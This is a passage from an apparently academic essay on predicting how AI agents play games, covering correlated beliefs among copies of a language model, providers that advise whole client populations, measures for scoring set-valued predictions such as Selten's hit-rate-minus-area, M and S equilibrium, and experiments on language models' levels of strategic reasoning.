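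A player can expect opponents to act alike even if no common event occurs when they choose. In Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, players 1 and 2 may have gone to the same business school, and player 3 doesn't know what the school teaches. Player 3 should expect them to act alike, even without knowing what they will do. Player 3 would learn something about the school, and therefore about player 2, from seeing player 1's choice, although Bernheim is right that neither classmate's choice affects the other's. Copies of a language model are like these classmates, but they share all their training.

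Brandenburger and Dekel's concept, correlated rationalizability, uses the same elimination procedure as before, but the belief $\mu$ can be any probability distribution over combinations of the opponents' surviving strategies. This doesn't change the prediction when there are two players, and with more players it can only add strategies. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) extend the idea to players who are unsure of the payoffs.

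Aumann also assumes that all players start from the same prior and differ only in their information. Rational play then forms a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of choices, possibly correlated across players, in which no player gains by deviating from its own part. A shared prior is more plausible for copies of one model than for agents from different developers.

### An agent that gains when its opponents agree

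Suppose an agent sends data to two services, each of which uses format 0 or format 1. The data is useful only if both services use the same format. The agent can prepare the data in format 0 ("Zero"), in format 1 ("One"), or in both, which takes extra work ("Match"). It can also do without the services ("Safe").

| | Both play 0 | They differ | Both play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
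| **One** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Match** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Safe** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Let $a$ be the probability that both play 0 and $b$ the probability that both play 1. Zero earns $3a$, One earns $3b$ and Match earns $2(a+b)$. Match does at least as well as Zero and One if neither $a$ nor $b$ is more than twice the other.

If the opponents choose independently and play 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then $a=pq$ and $b=(1-p)(1-q)$. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

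$$\sqrt a+\sqrt b\ \le\ \frac{p+q}{2}+\frac{(1-p)+(1-q)}{2}=1.$$

Under this limit, $a+b$ grows as $a$ and $b$ move apart, so Match does best when one is twice the other. The two values are then about 0.343 and 0.172, and Match earns about 1.03. This is less than the 1.5 that Safe earns, so Match is never a best reply to an independent belief.

Now suppose the opponents are copies that both play 0 or both play 1, with equal probability. Match earns 2, and each of the other options earns 1.5. More generally, Match is a best reply if the opponents agree at least 75% of the time and neither number accounts for more than two-thirds of the agreements.

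A forecaster who records only how often each opponent plays 0 can't tell whether Match is a good choice. Each opponent plays 0 half the time whether the two are independent coin-tossers or copies that always make the same choice, but Match earns 1 against the coin-tossers and 2 against the copies. The solution concept in *Correlated-belief equilibrium* requires a player's belief about each individual opponent to be correct, but lets the player treat the opponents' choices as correlated.

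Meeting copies doesn't always justify a correlated belief. If the agent knows that half of a large pool always plays 0 and the other half always plays 1, two random opponents will differ half the time, and Match earns only 1. The belief becomes correlated if copies tend to appear together, for instance because one company supplies both services, or if the agent doesn't know what a common model does.

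Suppose a share $w$ of the pool runs one model, which always plays the same number, but the agent doesn't know which number. The rest of the pool tosses coins. The agent's two opponents both run the common model with probability $w^2$, and otherwise they agree half the time, so they agree with probability $(1+w^2)/2$. This reaches 75% when $w$ is about 0.71. Once the agent learns which number the model plays, it should stop choosing Match. If $w$ is 0.8 and the model plays 0, Zero earns 2.43 and Match earns 1.64.

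### How one correlated belief can change the whole prediction

Allowing correlation can do more than add one strategy. In a game from Brandenburger and Dekel, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Player 3 earns 1 from A if player 1 chooses U, 1 from C if player 1 chooses D, 0.7 from B if the others choose (U, L) or (D, R), and nothing otherwise. When player 3 chooses B, players 1 and 2 each earn 2 if they choose (U, L) or (D, R), and nothing otherwise. When player 3 chooses A or C, player 1 earns 1 from U and nothing from D, and player 2 earns 1 from L and nothing from R.

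With independent beliefs, the chance that players 1 and 2 choose either of the two combinations is never greater than the chance of player 1's more likely choice, so at least one of A and C always beats B. Once B is ruled out, player 1 should choose U and player 2 should choose L. Player 3 should then choose A, which leaves (U, L, A) as the only predicted outcome.

But if player 3 thinks that U with L and D with R are equally likely, B earns 0.7, while A and C each earn 0.5. B survives, which gives players 1 and 2 a reason to choose D and R if each expects the other to do so. All seven strategies then survive, so the forecaster can't rule any of them out.

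### Shared training and communication

Agents can also make similar choices because they communicate. A forecaster needs to know whether communication or shared training makes their choices similar, because closing a communication channel won't remove similarity that comes from training. Communication also lets agents divide up roles, whereas shared training tends to make them all choose the same one.

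One way to test whether training alone explains why agents agree is to compare pairs in the same encounter with pairs drawn from different encounters, all given the same instructions. If training is the only cause, two agents that meet should agree no more often than two that never met. Extra agreement within encounters would suggest communication, or information that only those two agents share. Experiments that keep copies apart measure the agreement that doesn't depend on communication.

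*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 16 language models and 301 people. It used 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. One task accepted any valid answer, another required an answer that matched an unseen partner's, and a third required one that differed from the partner's. Each model answered each request 50 times per task, with no shared memory.

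| Task | Two copies of a model agree | Two different models agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The first row shows how similar the answers are when nobody has a reason to agree or differ. The models also respond to incentives. They named the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do, but in 78.8% when they had to match.

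When any valid answer was acceptable, only two of the 16 models agreed with their own copies at least 75% of the time, the rate Match requires. When the models were trying to match, seven did. Copies would probably agree more often in the format example, since there are only two formats and even copies choosing at random would agree half the time. But an agent that can query the opponents' model can often find out which answer it usually gives, and should then choose Zero or One instead.

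According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), guaranteeing a unique focal point requires strong assumptions, such as that all players find the same options salient and break ties the same way. Copies of one model come closer to meeting these assumptions than different models do, which helps them when they need to choose the same option but hurts them when they need to choose different ones. Ballestero and colleagues got the models to differ more often by sampling their answers more randomly, or by telling them to list many answers and pick one at random. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy, or a person, had little effect on average.

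In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players ran the same model, then had them play single-round games without communicating. A score of 1 means the copies got the best joint result, 0 means they did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 means they got the worst joint result. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, several small models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

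Two copies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities can differ at most half the time, so to score that high, the copies must have used some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which would be enough, but deployed agents may not have such labels.

Results were worse in team games with four to six agents. The two best open-weight models still beat the equilibrium in most types of game with two actions, but clearly did so in only one type with three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether those models would also do worse.

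Different developers' models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models made more similar errors, so models may not become more varied as they improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, but it tested only 46 questions. All these results come from questions with correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how similarly the models would play a game.

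### Providers that advise whole populations

So far, each agent has chosen only for itself. In that case, correlated beliefs can't justify cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. Cooperation may be justifiable if one decision-maker chooses for many agents at once.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few providers, such as AI companies, that advise large populations of clients. The clients meet at random to play a base game and always follow their provider's instructions. They know their own role but not who advises their opponents. Each provider wants to maximize its clients' total payoff.

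A provider's strategy is a distribution of instructions. Its strategy set is infinite even if its clients have only two actions, because it can tell any fraction of them to take the first. But Shaki and colleagues show that, for equilibrium payoffs in a single round, we need only consider providers that tell all their clients in a role to take the same action, which the provider may choose at random. With two roles and two actions, there are only four such combinations of instructions.

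If each provider advises only one role, its clients never play each other. The provider takes the other roles' behaviour as given and can do no better than tell every client to choose a best reply. The clients' combined play is then a mixed equilibrium of the base game, and every mixed equilibrium can arise this way. This is Nash's mass-action result, with providers in place of individuals.

The number of providers can still affect which strategies are rationalizable. In the converter game from earlier, H is not rationalizable with point beliefs if one provider advises all the column players, because no belief would lead that provider to tell some clients to choose X and others Y. But suppose two providers each advise at least a third of the column players. The row players' provider can be certain that one will advise X and the other Y, and H is then a best reply. The column providers could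 justify this advice if one is certain that the row players will choose A and the other is certain that they will choose B.

### When a provider advises both sides

New equilibria can appear when a provider advises more than one role. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Shaki and colleagues, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role, and the other advises 10%.

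In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they average $0.9(-2)+0.1(-5)=-2.3$. They would average −2.7 if the provider told clients in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect, and −4 if it told everyone to defect. The small provider's clients average $0.9(0)+0.1(-4)=-0.4$, compared with −2 if they cooperated.

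Both groups do better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected, but the small provider's clients gain more. The same instructions remain an equilibrium as long as the large provider has at least 60% of the clients. Below 60%, the small provider's clients meet each other so often that the provider should tell one of its roles to cooperate.

Size is an advantage in another of Shaki and colleagues' games. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. With the same 90% and 10% shares, each provider tosses a coin and tells all its clients to choose the same number. If the two numbers differ, the large provider's clients average 36 and the small one's average 9.3. If they agree, everyone averages 33.3. The large provider therefore wants the numbers to differ and the small one wants them to agree, much as in Matching Pennies. (In a third example, with a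 prize for groups of exactly four, a medium-sized provider's clients do best.)

The coin tosses in this equilibrium correlate the clients' choices in a way that makes Match attractive. Two random clients agree 91% of the time, and each number is equally likely. An outside agent facing the Match game would therefore earn 1.82 from Match, even though it knows the providers' strategies exactly.

### Repeated play between providers

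Clients who are rematched at random can't easily punish defectors, but their providers meet in every round. Shaki and colleagues prove that providers who care enough about the future can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each provider more than the others could limit it to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the small provider can limit the large one's clients to a payoff of −2.3, and the large provider can limit the small one's to −4. Universal cooperation gives everyone −2, so the providers can sustain it.

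With three or more providers, the hard part is finding out who broke the agreement. Providers see the actions in their clients' games, but not who advised the opponents. Shaki and colleagues' solution is to review one provider at a time:

- The provider under review occasionally departs from the agreement on purpose, at random times that only it knows.
- The others know its share of clients, so they know how far it could shift total behaviour by itself.
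- If another provider cheats often enough, some of its cheating will coincide with these tests and shift behaviour further than that. This clears the provider under review, and the next review begins.
- If departures are too frequent but never too large for one provider to cause, the others punish the provider under review for a fixed time.

The equilibrium is only approximate, so cheating may still bring a small gain. It also doesn't require the punishers to want to carry out the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing the small provider means telling everyone to defect, which lowers the payoff of the large provider's own clients from −2.3 to −4. Like Kang's theorem, this one doesn't determine which outcome will emerge.

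### Do providers optimize over all their clients?

Shaki and colleagues present their model as a possible future rather than a description of current AI systems, which they say are typically optimized to give each user a useful response. They give two reasons to expect a change. Pricing algorithms have learned to collude without anyone programming them to, and developers already train language models on users' preferences, which may roughly track users' average payoff.

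The second reason seems weak, because feedback on separate responses doesn't capture how advice to one client affects another. In the prisoner's dilemma, any single client of the large provider would average −0.4 by defecting and −2.3 by cooperating. A provider that optimized each response separately would therefore tell every client to defect, and they would all get −4.

Testing a new version on a few clients could mislead the provider in the same way. Suppose the large provider gives 5% of its clients a version that defects. Those clients would average −0.58, while its other clients would average about −2.4. The new version would look much better, but if the provider gave it to everyone, they would all get −4. To measure the effect of a full rollout, the provider would have to compare whole populations that don't interact with each other.

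Online advertising may be closer to the model. Shaki and colleagues note that one bidding platform may act for several advertisers who want the same slot, so it can account for how their bids affect each other. But clients can switch providers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a client who moved from the large provider to the small one would gain 1.9 points, and if enough clients did so, the large provider would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

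Copies may also cooperate without any provider optimizing over them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Sinishaw and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection would score 0. It may have reasoned that its copy would choose as it did, or it may simply tend to cooperate. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every model knew it was playing a copy.

Cooperation between copies may break down in a mixed population. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. In every pairing of a larger model with an 8-billion-parameter model, both ended up defecting, because the small model defected and the larger one defected in response. In Shaki and colleagues' example, the large provider keeps its clients cooperating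 partly because the clients can't tell which opponents will defect.

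## How can a prediction that names a set of strategies be scored?

Rationalizability gives a forecaster a list of strategies that agents may play, without probabilities. An obvious way to score the list is by its hit rate, the share of observed choices that are on it. Adding a strategy can never lower the hit rate, so a forecaster scored on hit rate alone would do best to list every strategy, which guarantees a perfect score.

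### Subtracting the size of the set

Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker proposed a correction in 1983. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, gives the formula

$$m=r-a,$$

where $r$ is the hit rate and $a$ is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the prediction covers.

Suppose 60% of row agents in the A/B/H game play the safe option H and the rest play A or B.

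| Prediction | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (point-rationalizable) | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| A, B or H (rationalizable) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H only | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A set of strategies picked at random scores 0 on average, because its expected hit rate equals its area. The point-rationalizable set scores below 0. The full set scores 0 whatever the agents do, so its score shows only that rationalizability doesn't help predict the row player in this game, and is not evidence against the concept. The forecaster who named H needed a reason beyond rationalizability, such as knowing that the column pool was mixed.

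Adding a strategy to the set raises the hit rate by that strategy's share of play and the area by one over the total number of strategies, so it improves the score only if agents play the strategy more often than average. Selten compares this score with two others, $r/a$ and $(r-a)/(1-a)$. To see how they differ, suppose agents play five strategies with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the forecaster names the most common ones.

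| Strategies named | $r-a$ | $r/a$ | $(r-a)/(1-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

The difference is highest when a prediction names the two strategies that agents play more than 20% of the time. The simple ratio favours naming only the most common strategy, and the last formula favours naming all but the rarest. Cueva (2026) explains in *Theory as Data Compression* that Selten rejected both alternatives because they always favour these extremes.

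Selten also derives the difference $r-a$ from axioms. The score should rise with the hit rate and fall with the area, and naming everything should score the same as naming nothing. The score for pooled data should be the weighted average of the scores for its parts. Only $r-a$ meets these requirements, apart from changes of unit and zero point. The averaging requirement is convenient for combining results from several pools, but it also forces the formula to be linear, and Cueva's own measure does not use it.

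The area depends on how the forecaster lists the strategies. If H were listed as two nearly identical strategies, the point-rationalizable set would cover half the strategies instead of two-thirds, and its score would rise from −0.27 to −0.1 with no change in behaviour. The area also doesn't measure what a set looks like. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives an example of two models that each allow half of the possible patterns, but only one captures a clear regularity.

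### Tolerance and scale

These difficulties get worse when there are infinitely many strategies. In the tracker-avoider game, point beliefs leave the tracker with only the strategies 0 and 1, while mixed beliefs leave the whole interval. Two points have no length, so the area of the first prediction is 0 and its score can't be negative. But if choices vary continuously, trackers will almost never hit either point exactly, even when they aim for one and miss only slightly.

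The forecaster therefore needs a tolerance. If every choice within 0.05 of 0 or 1 counts as a hit, the two end points have a combined area of 0.1. The equilibrium choice, 1/2, has the same area because the tolerance extends 0.05 on each side of it. If 20% of trackers choose numbers within 0.05 of an end point and 50% choose numbers within 0.05 of 1/2, the end points score 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the equilibrium scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The whole interval still scores 0.

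The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the choice of theory. Suppose the trackers' choices are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The equilibrium prediction then scores 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.01, 0.8 with a tolerance of 0.1, and 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.25. So the forecaster should fix the tolerance before seeing the data, and payoffs can help in choosing it. A tracker that misses its best reply by $d$ loses $d^2$, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows losses of up to 0.0025.

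Rescaling the strategy also changes the score. Suppose $x$ is the area of a square plot and the analyst instead records the length of its side, $\sqrt{x}$. The choices near the ends are the same as before, but they now cover 0 to 0.224 and 0.975 to 1, or about 0.25 of the scale. With the same 20% of hits, the score drops from 0.1 to −0.05. Neither scale is more correct. If agents can choose any integer, there is no way to give every choice equal weight.

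A forecaster can avoid this by replacing length with a reference distribution, such as the choices agents make when they don't know the payoffs. The area is then the share of those choices that fall inside the set, which is the same on any scale. But the score depends on which reference distribution the forecaster picks.

### Turning a set into probabilities

The logarithmic score can rate a forecast that gives probabilities without measuring a set. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The score is 0 if that probability was 1, and negative otherwise. Forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Cueva interprets the negative of the score as the length of the message needed to record the outcome, using a code based on the forecast.

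To compute a logarithmic score for a set, we have to divide the probability among its members. Strategies outside the set also need some probability, because the score is minus infinity if anyone plays a strategy with zero probability. Cueva gives each strategy in the set a weight of 1 and each strategy outside it a weight of one over the total number of strategies, then scales the weights to add up to 1. The first three rows below show the scores this method gives for a pool in which 60% play H, 20% A and 20% B.

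| Forecast | Probability of H | Probability of A and of B | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 14% | 43% each | −1.51 |
| A, B or H | 33% | 33% each | −1.10 |
| H | 60% | 20% each | −0.95 |
| H, with more confidence | 90% | 5% each | −1.26 |

Cueva's rule ranks the three sets in the same order as Selten's measure. The forecast for H happens to match the pool exactly, so no other fixed forecast could beat it. But a forecaster who names H with 90% confidence does worse than one who treats all three strategies as equally likely. The two forecasts for H name the same set and differ only in the probabilities added to it.

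The two measures can also disagree about whether a theory is useful. Cueva reanalyzes an experiment in which 96 people played a prisoner's dilemma with one player moving first. Each person chose a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, which makes eight possible plans. The best of five theories allowed three plans, which 55% of participants chose, so its Selten score was $0.552-0.375=0.18$. When the theory was converted to probabilities, its code was 7% longer than one that assumed all eight plans were equally likely. A third of the participants always defected, but the theory gave that plan no more probability than any other plan it excluded. A version with random errors, in which people make costly mistakes less often, gave this plan more probability and shortened the code by 11%.

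The quadratic score is an alternative to the logarithmic score that stays finite even when the forecast ruled out what happened. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) shows that four desirable properties single out the quadratic score.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

A score of −0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing how well anyone could have done. Drew Fudenberg and co-authors address this with completeness, the subject of *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). If $e$ is average prediction error, completeness is

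$$\kappa=\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{model}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{best possible}}}.$$

In the pool above, with the reversed log score as the error, a forecast of equal probabilities has an error of 1.10 and the best possible forecast has an error of 0.95. A model with an error of 1.00 is therefore about 67% complete. This percentage depends on the data set and on what the forecaster can observe. If the forecaster learns which developer built each agent, the best possible error may fall, which would make the same model less complete.

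A model can score high on completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. To measure restrictiveness, the analyst generates many artificial patterns of behaviour and fits the model to each as closely as possible. Restrictiveness is the average remaining discrepancy divided by a fixed baseline's average discrepancy on the same patterns.

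For example, a model might require A and B to be equally common but leave the share of H free. Suppose the artificial patterns are drawn evenly from all possible splits between A, B and H, and the baseline is equal thirds. If discrepancy is measured as squared distance, the model's average discrepancy is half the baseline's, so its restrictiveness is 0.5. A model that allows any split has a restrictiveness of 0.

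Selten's area can't measure this, because the splits in which A and B are equal form a line through the triangle of all possible splits, and a line has no area. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that any theory with only a few adjustable parameters has this problem, so they all look maximally precise when measured by area.

Completeness and restrictiveness don't determine which model to use when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. Cueva notes that this is the common case. His version of the two measures combines fit and flexibility into a single message length, which always ranks the models.

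Rationalizability allows any split between A, B and H, so a forecaster must add a distribution before scoring it for completeness and restrictiveness. If the forecaster may pick the split after seeing the data, rationalizability is 100% complete and has a restrictiveness of 0, whatever the agents do. Einsiedler therefore treats a distribution, fixed in advance, as part of the theory.

In the A/B/H game, it is natural to put this distribution over the row players' beliefs. If the probabilities they assign to X are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of them will play each strategy, and completeness is 0. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, about 56% will play H and 22% each will play A and B, and completeness is 97%. Both assumptions are consistent with rationalizability, so the better score comes entirely from the choice of beliefs.

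Einsiedler's results for choices between lotteries show how much can depend on the added distribution. She compared models fitted to an experiment's data with predictions that used only parameter values from earlier studies. These predictions kept 85% of the fitted model's completeness for expected utility, but only 3% for disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike results worse than they expected. She also shows that the distribution can describe either uncertainty about one typical agent or real differences between agents. A forecaster facing a mixed population needs the second reading, under which a forecast with the right average but too little spread loses points.

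### M equilibrium

*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) proposes a concept that predicts a set of choices together with a set of beliefs. Players may make mistakes, but they choose better strategies more often than worse ones. Their beliefs may be wrong and may differ from one another, as long as each player's beliefs imply the same ranking of that player's strategies as correct beliefs would.

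In the A/B/H game, this links the two pools:

| Share of column pool playing X | Row strategies, from most to least common |
|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | A, H, B |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | H, A, B |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | H, B, A |
| Below 1/3 | B, H, A |

M equilibrium requires the row players' beliefs about X's share to lie in the same range as its actual share. If 60% of the column pool plays X, a row player who thinks the share is 52% is accurate enough. For each column share, M equilibrium allows only one of the six orders of A, B and H, so it covers a sixth of all combinations of shares, while rationalizability covers all of them.

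Goeree and Louis tested the concept with people who met a new opponent each round, chose a strategy and stated their beliefs for a chance at a prize. The first experiment used five asymmetric versions of Matching Pennies that differed only by constants added to the payoffs, which left every best reply unchanged. Nash equilibrium, level-$k$ models and the usual "logit" form of quantal response equilibrium therefore each predict the same play in all five. In the logit form, players have correct beliefs but make mistakes, less often when a mistake would lose them more payoff. Yet choices and beliefs varied between the versions, and average beliefs didn't match average choices.

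M equilibrium predicted that the row players would choose their first option between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, and that the column players would choose theirs at most half the time. These ranges cover a sixth of all possible pairs of averages. All five observed pairs fell inside them, for a Selten score of 0.83. The prediction for beliefs covered 5/12 of the possibilities. But individual players chose a best reply to their own stated beliefs only 65% of the time.

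The results for games with three strategies are harder to judge. In one game, 62% of choices were in a region that M equilibrium allows but logit quantal response equilibrium doesn't. In another, the average choices fell outside all four M equilibria. Goeree and Louis argue that this happened because participants were playing different M equilibria. When they grouped participants' answers by stated belief, most groups' average choices were in or close to the matching set. This explanation is plausible, but forming groups after the fact and accepting near misses makes the theory's prediction easier to satisfy than its area indicates.

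The same thing can happen when a forecaster combines data from different pools. Suppose row agents in one market play A 60% of the time, H 30% and B 10%, while those in another play A 10%, H 30% and B 60%. Each market can be in M equilibrium. But if the two are combined with equal weight, A and B are each played 35% of the time and H 30%, and no M equilibrium of this game allows H to be the least common strategy.

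Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, find M equilibrium too loose in some games and too strict in others. If one option pays $10 and the other pays nothing, M equilibrium allows any outcome in which at least half the players take the money. In one of their own games, it allows only an exactly even split among three strategies, but participants didn't split that way.

Goeree and García-Pola's alternative, S equilibrium, requires only that beliefs identify the correct best strategy. Players must choose that strategy most often, and each worse one less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ as often. Goeree and García-Pola use Selten's measure to choose $\varepsilon$. The resulting sets cover 5% of the possible choice probabilities and capture 58% of the data, for a score of 0.53. That score may be slightly too high because they used the data to help set $\varepsilon$, but they report that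 S equilibrium also beat level-$k$ and quantal response equilibrium out of sample.

They also argue that theories with point predictions often allow a large set of outcomes when their parameters can be fitted to the data. In one of their games with two options, level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B. A forecaster who can adjust the share of each level after seeing the data can match any frequency of A, so the prediction has an area of 1. If the levels must follow a Poisson distribution, the frequency of A must lie between 1/2 and 5/8, an area of 1/8. M equilibrium allows frequencies from 1/2 to 2/3, an area of 1/6.

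## How do language models play against different kinds of opponents?

The players in those experiments were people. Researchers have since had language models play many of the same games, often to estimate how many steps the models reason ahead. A forecaster would also like to know whether a model facing a mixed population responds to the whole mix or only to the choice it thinks is most likely. Most of the experiments with models don't show which, because both kinds of belief lead to the same choice in most of the games.

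### Guessing against students and experts

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 and 2025 play the guessing game against a hypothetical group of people described in the prompt. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 scenarios copied from human experiments. The scenarios below had 18 players and a target of 2/3 of the average guess.

| Average guess | Against first-year economics students | Against a game theory conference audience |
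|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Guess that would hit the target | 19.2 | 12.4 |

All five models guessed lower against the experts. Alekseenko and colleagues call the models more sophisticated than people because their guesses are usually closer to the equilibrium of 0. But the last row, which assumes the other 17 players guess what these people guessed on average, shows that lower isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the target in both columns. Llama 4 Maverick nearly played the equilibrium against the experts, missing the target by almost 12.

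The prompt also described the model as a member of its opponents' group, with the same skills and knowledge. A model might therefore guess lower in the expert scenario because it is playing an expert, rather than because it expects experts to guess low. Separating these explanations would require changing the opponents in the prompt while keeping the model's role fixed.

Older Llama models give a rough idea of how large a model has to be to guess much lower against opponents described as experts than against those described as students. The 405-billion-parameter version lowered its average guess from 29.4 against the students to 11.6 against the experts. The 70-billion version's average fell only from 35.5 to 33.1, and the 8-billion version's rose.

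### What a guess says about the belief behind it

Suppose half of a large group guesses 0 and the other half guesses 60. The average is 30, so the target is 20. If everyone guesses 30 instead, the target is also 20. A player who aims at the target will guess 20 and win in both cases, so its guess doesn't show whether it expected a divided group or a uniform one. (The cases aren't quite identical, because a guess of 5 would beat the divided group and lose to the uniform one. But no one aiming at the target would guess 5.)

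With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower number wins. This makes 0 a dominant strategy, since no other number does better against any choice by the opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether any of the 500 explanations in their two-player scenarios contained this argument, and it found none. The models therefore seem to have failed to recognize the dominant strategy, although some still played it. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses against a conference audience had a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 4.35, which is what 48 guesses of 0 and two of 22 would give.

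The two-player game can also reveal a little about beliefs. A guess of 22 is a best reply only if the player is sure that its opponent will guess more than 22. Otherwise, 0 does better. In one answer, GPT-4o mini reasoned that the students might choose by intuition or at random, which is a mixed belief, but then it chose 22, which only a much narrower belief could justify.

### Does a model have a level of reasoning?

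Researchers often summarize a player's guesses as a level in the level-$k$ model. Kader and Lee (2024) put models trained for reasoning at about three levels and people at fewer than two.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a model's size sets its level and that the level then stays fixed during a game. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence from the guessing game is weak. Larger models guessed lower only if two of the six sizes are left out, and the remaining four would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Storing the parameters of one omitted model, which has 3 billion, in eight bits instead of four should hardly matter, but it moved the model's guess from about 0.9, near the equilibrium, to 44.5, which is below level 1.

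The largest model guessed 44.44 every time, regardless of the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). If level-0 players average 50, this guess also reflects shallower reasoning than level 1. But the model could have reached 44.44 through two rounds of elimination. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, and if nobody guesses above 66.7, two-thirds of the average can't exceed 44.4. We can't tell from the guess alone which kind of reasoning produced it.

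Teo also used a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. When Teo told the largest model how much the others contributed on average, it gave roughly half a token more for each extra token they gave. A player that wants only tokens for itself should contribute nothing, whatever the others do, because it gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one it gives. So a model that gives more when the others do isn't choosing a best reply to any belief about them, and may instead be reciprocating or just imitating.

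Over ten rounds, people's contributions in the original experiment fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo takes this as evidence that the models don't revise their beliefs as they play. That seems plausible for these models, but the study is a working draft that covers one model family and two games. Teo says other families may behave differently.

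One of Teo's findings should be useful for simulating a mixed population. Raising the temperature spread a model's choices more widely around the same point, but didn't produce several distinct types of player. Combining models with different settings raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

### Games built to separate the levels

In many games, an observer can't work out a player's level from its choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two agents who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best reply is always to claim whatever the other leaves. If a level-0 agent claims two of five identical items, a level-1 agent claims three, and a level-2 agent claims two again. Zhang and Sarkar object that studies like Jia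 and colleagues' *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), which used familiar coordination and signalling games, don't check whether each level leads to a different choice.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which it does, up to level 9 or 10. In one, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number or 8 if it is exactly 1 below. A level-0 player picks 70, so level 1 picks 68, level 2 picks 66, and so on down to 50.

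They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the first condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, in words or as a number. Three of the models usually gave the right reply, with accuracies from 71% to 93% across the games. Sonnet scored only 41% to 54%, but at least 91% of its answers were within one level of the right one. It computed the individual best replies correctly but stopped one step too early.

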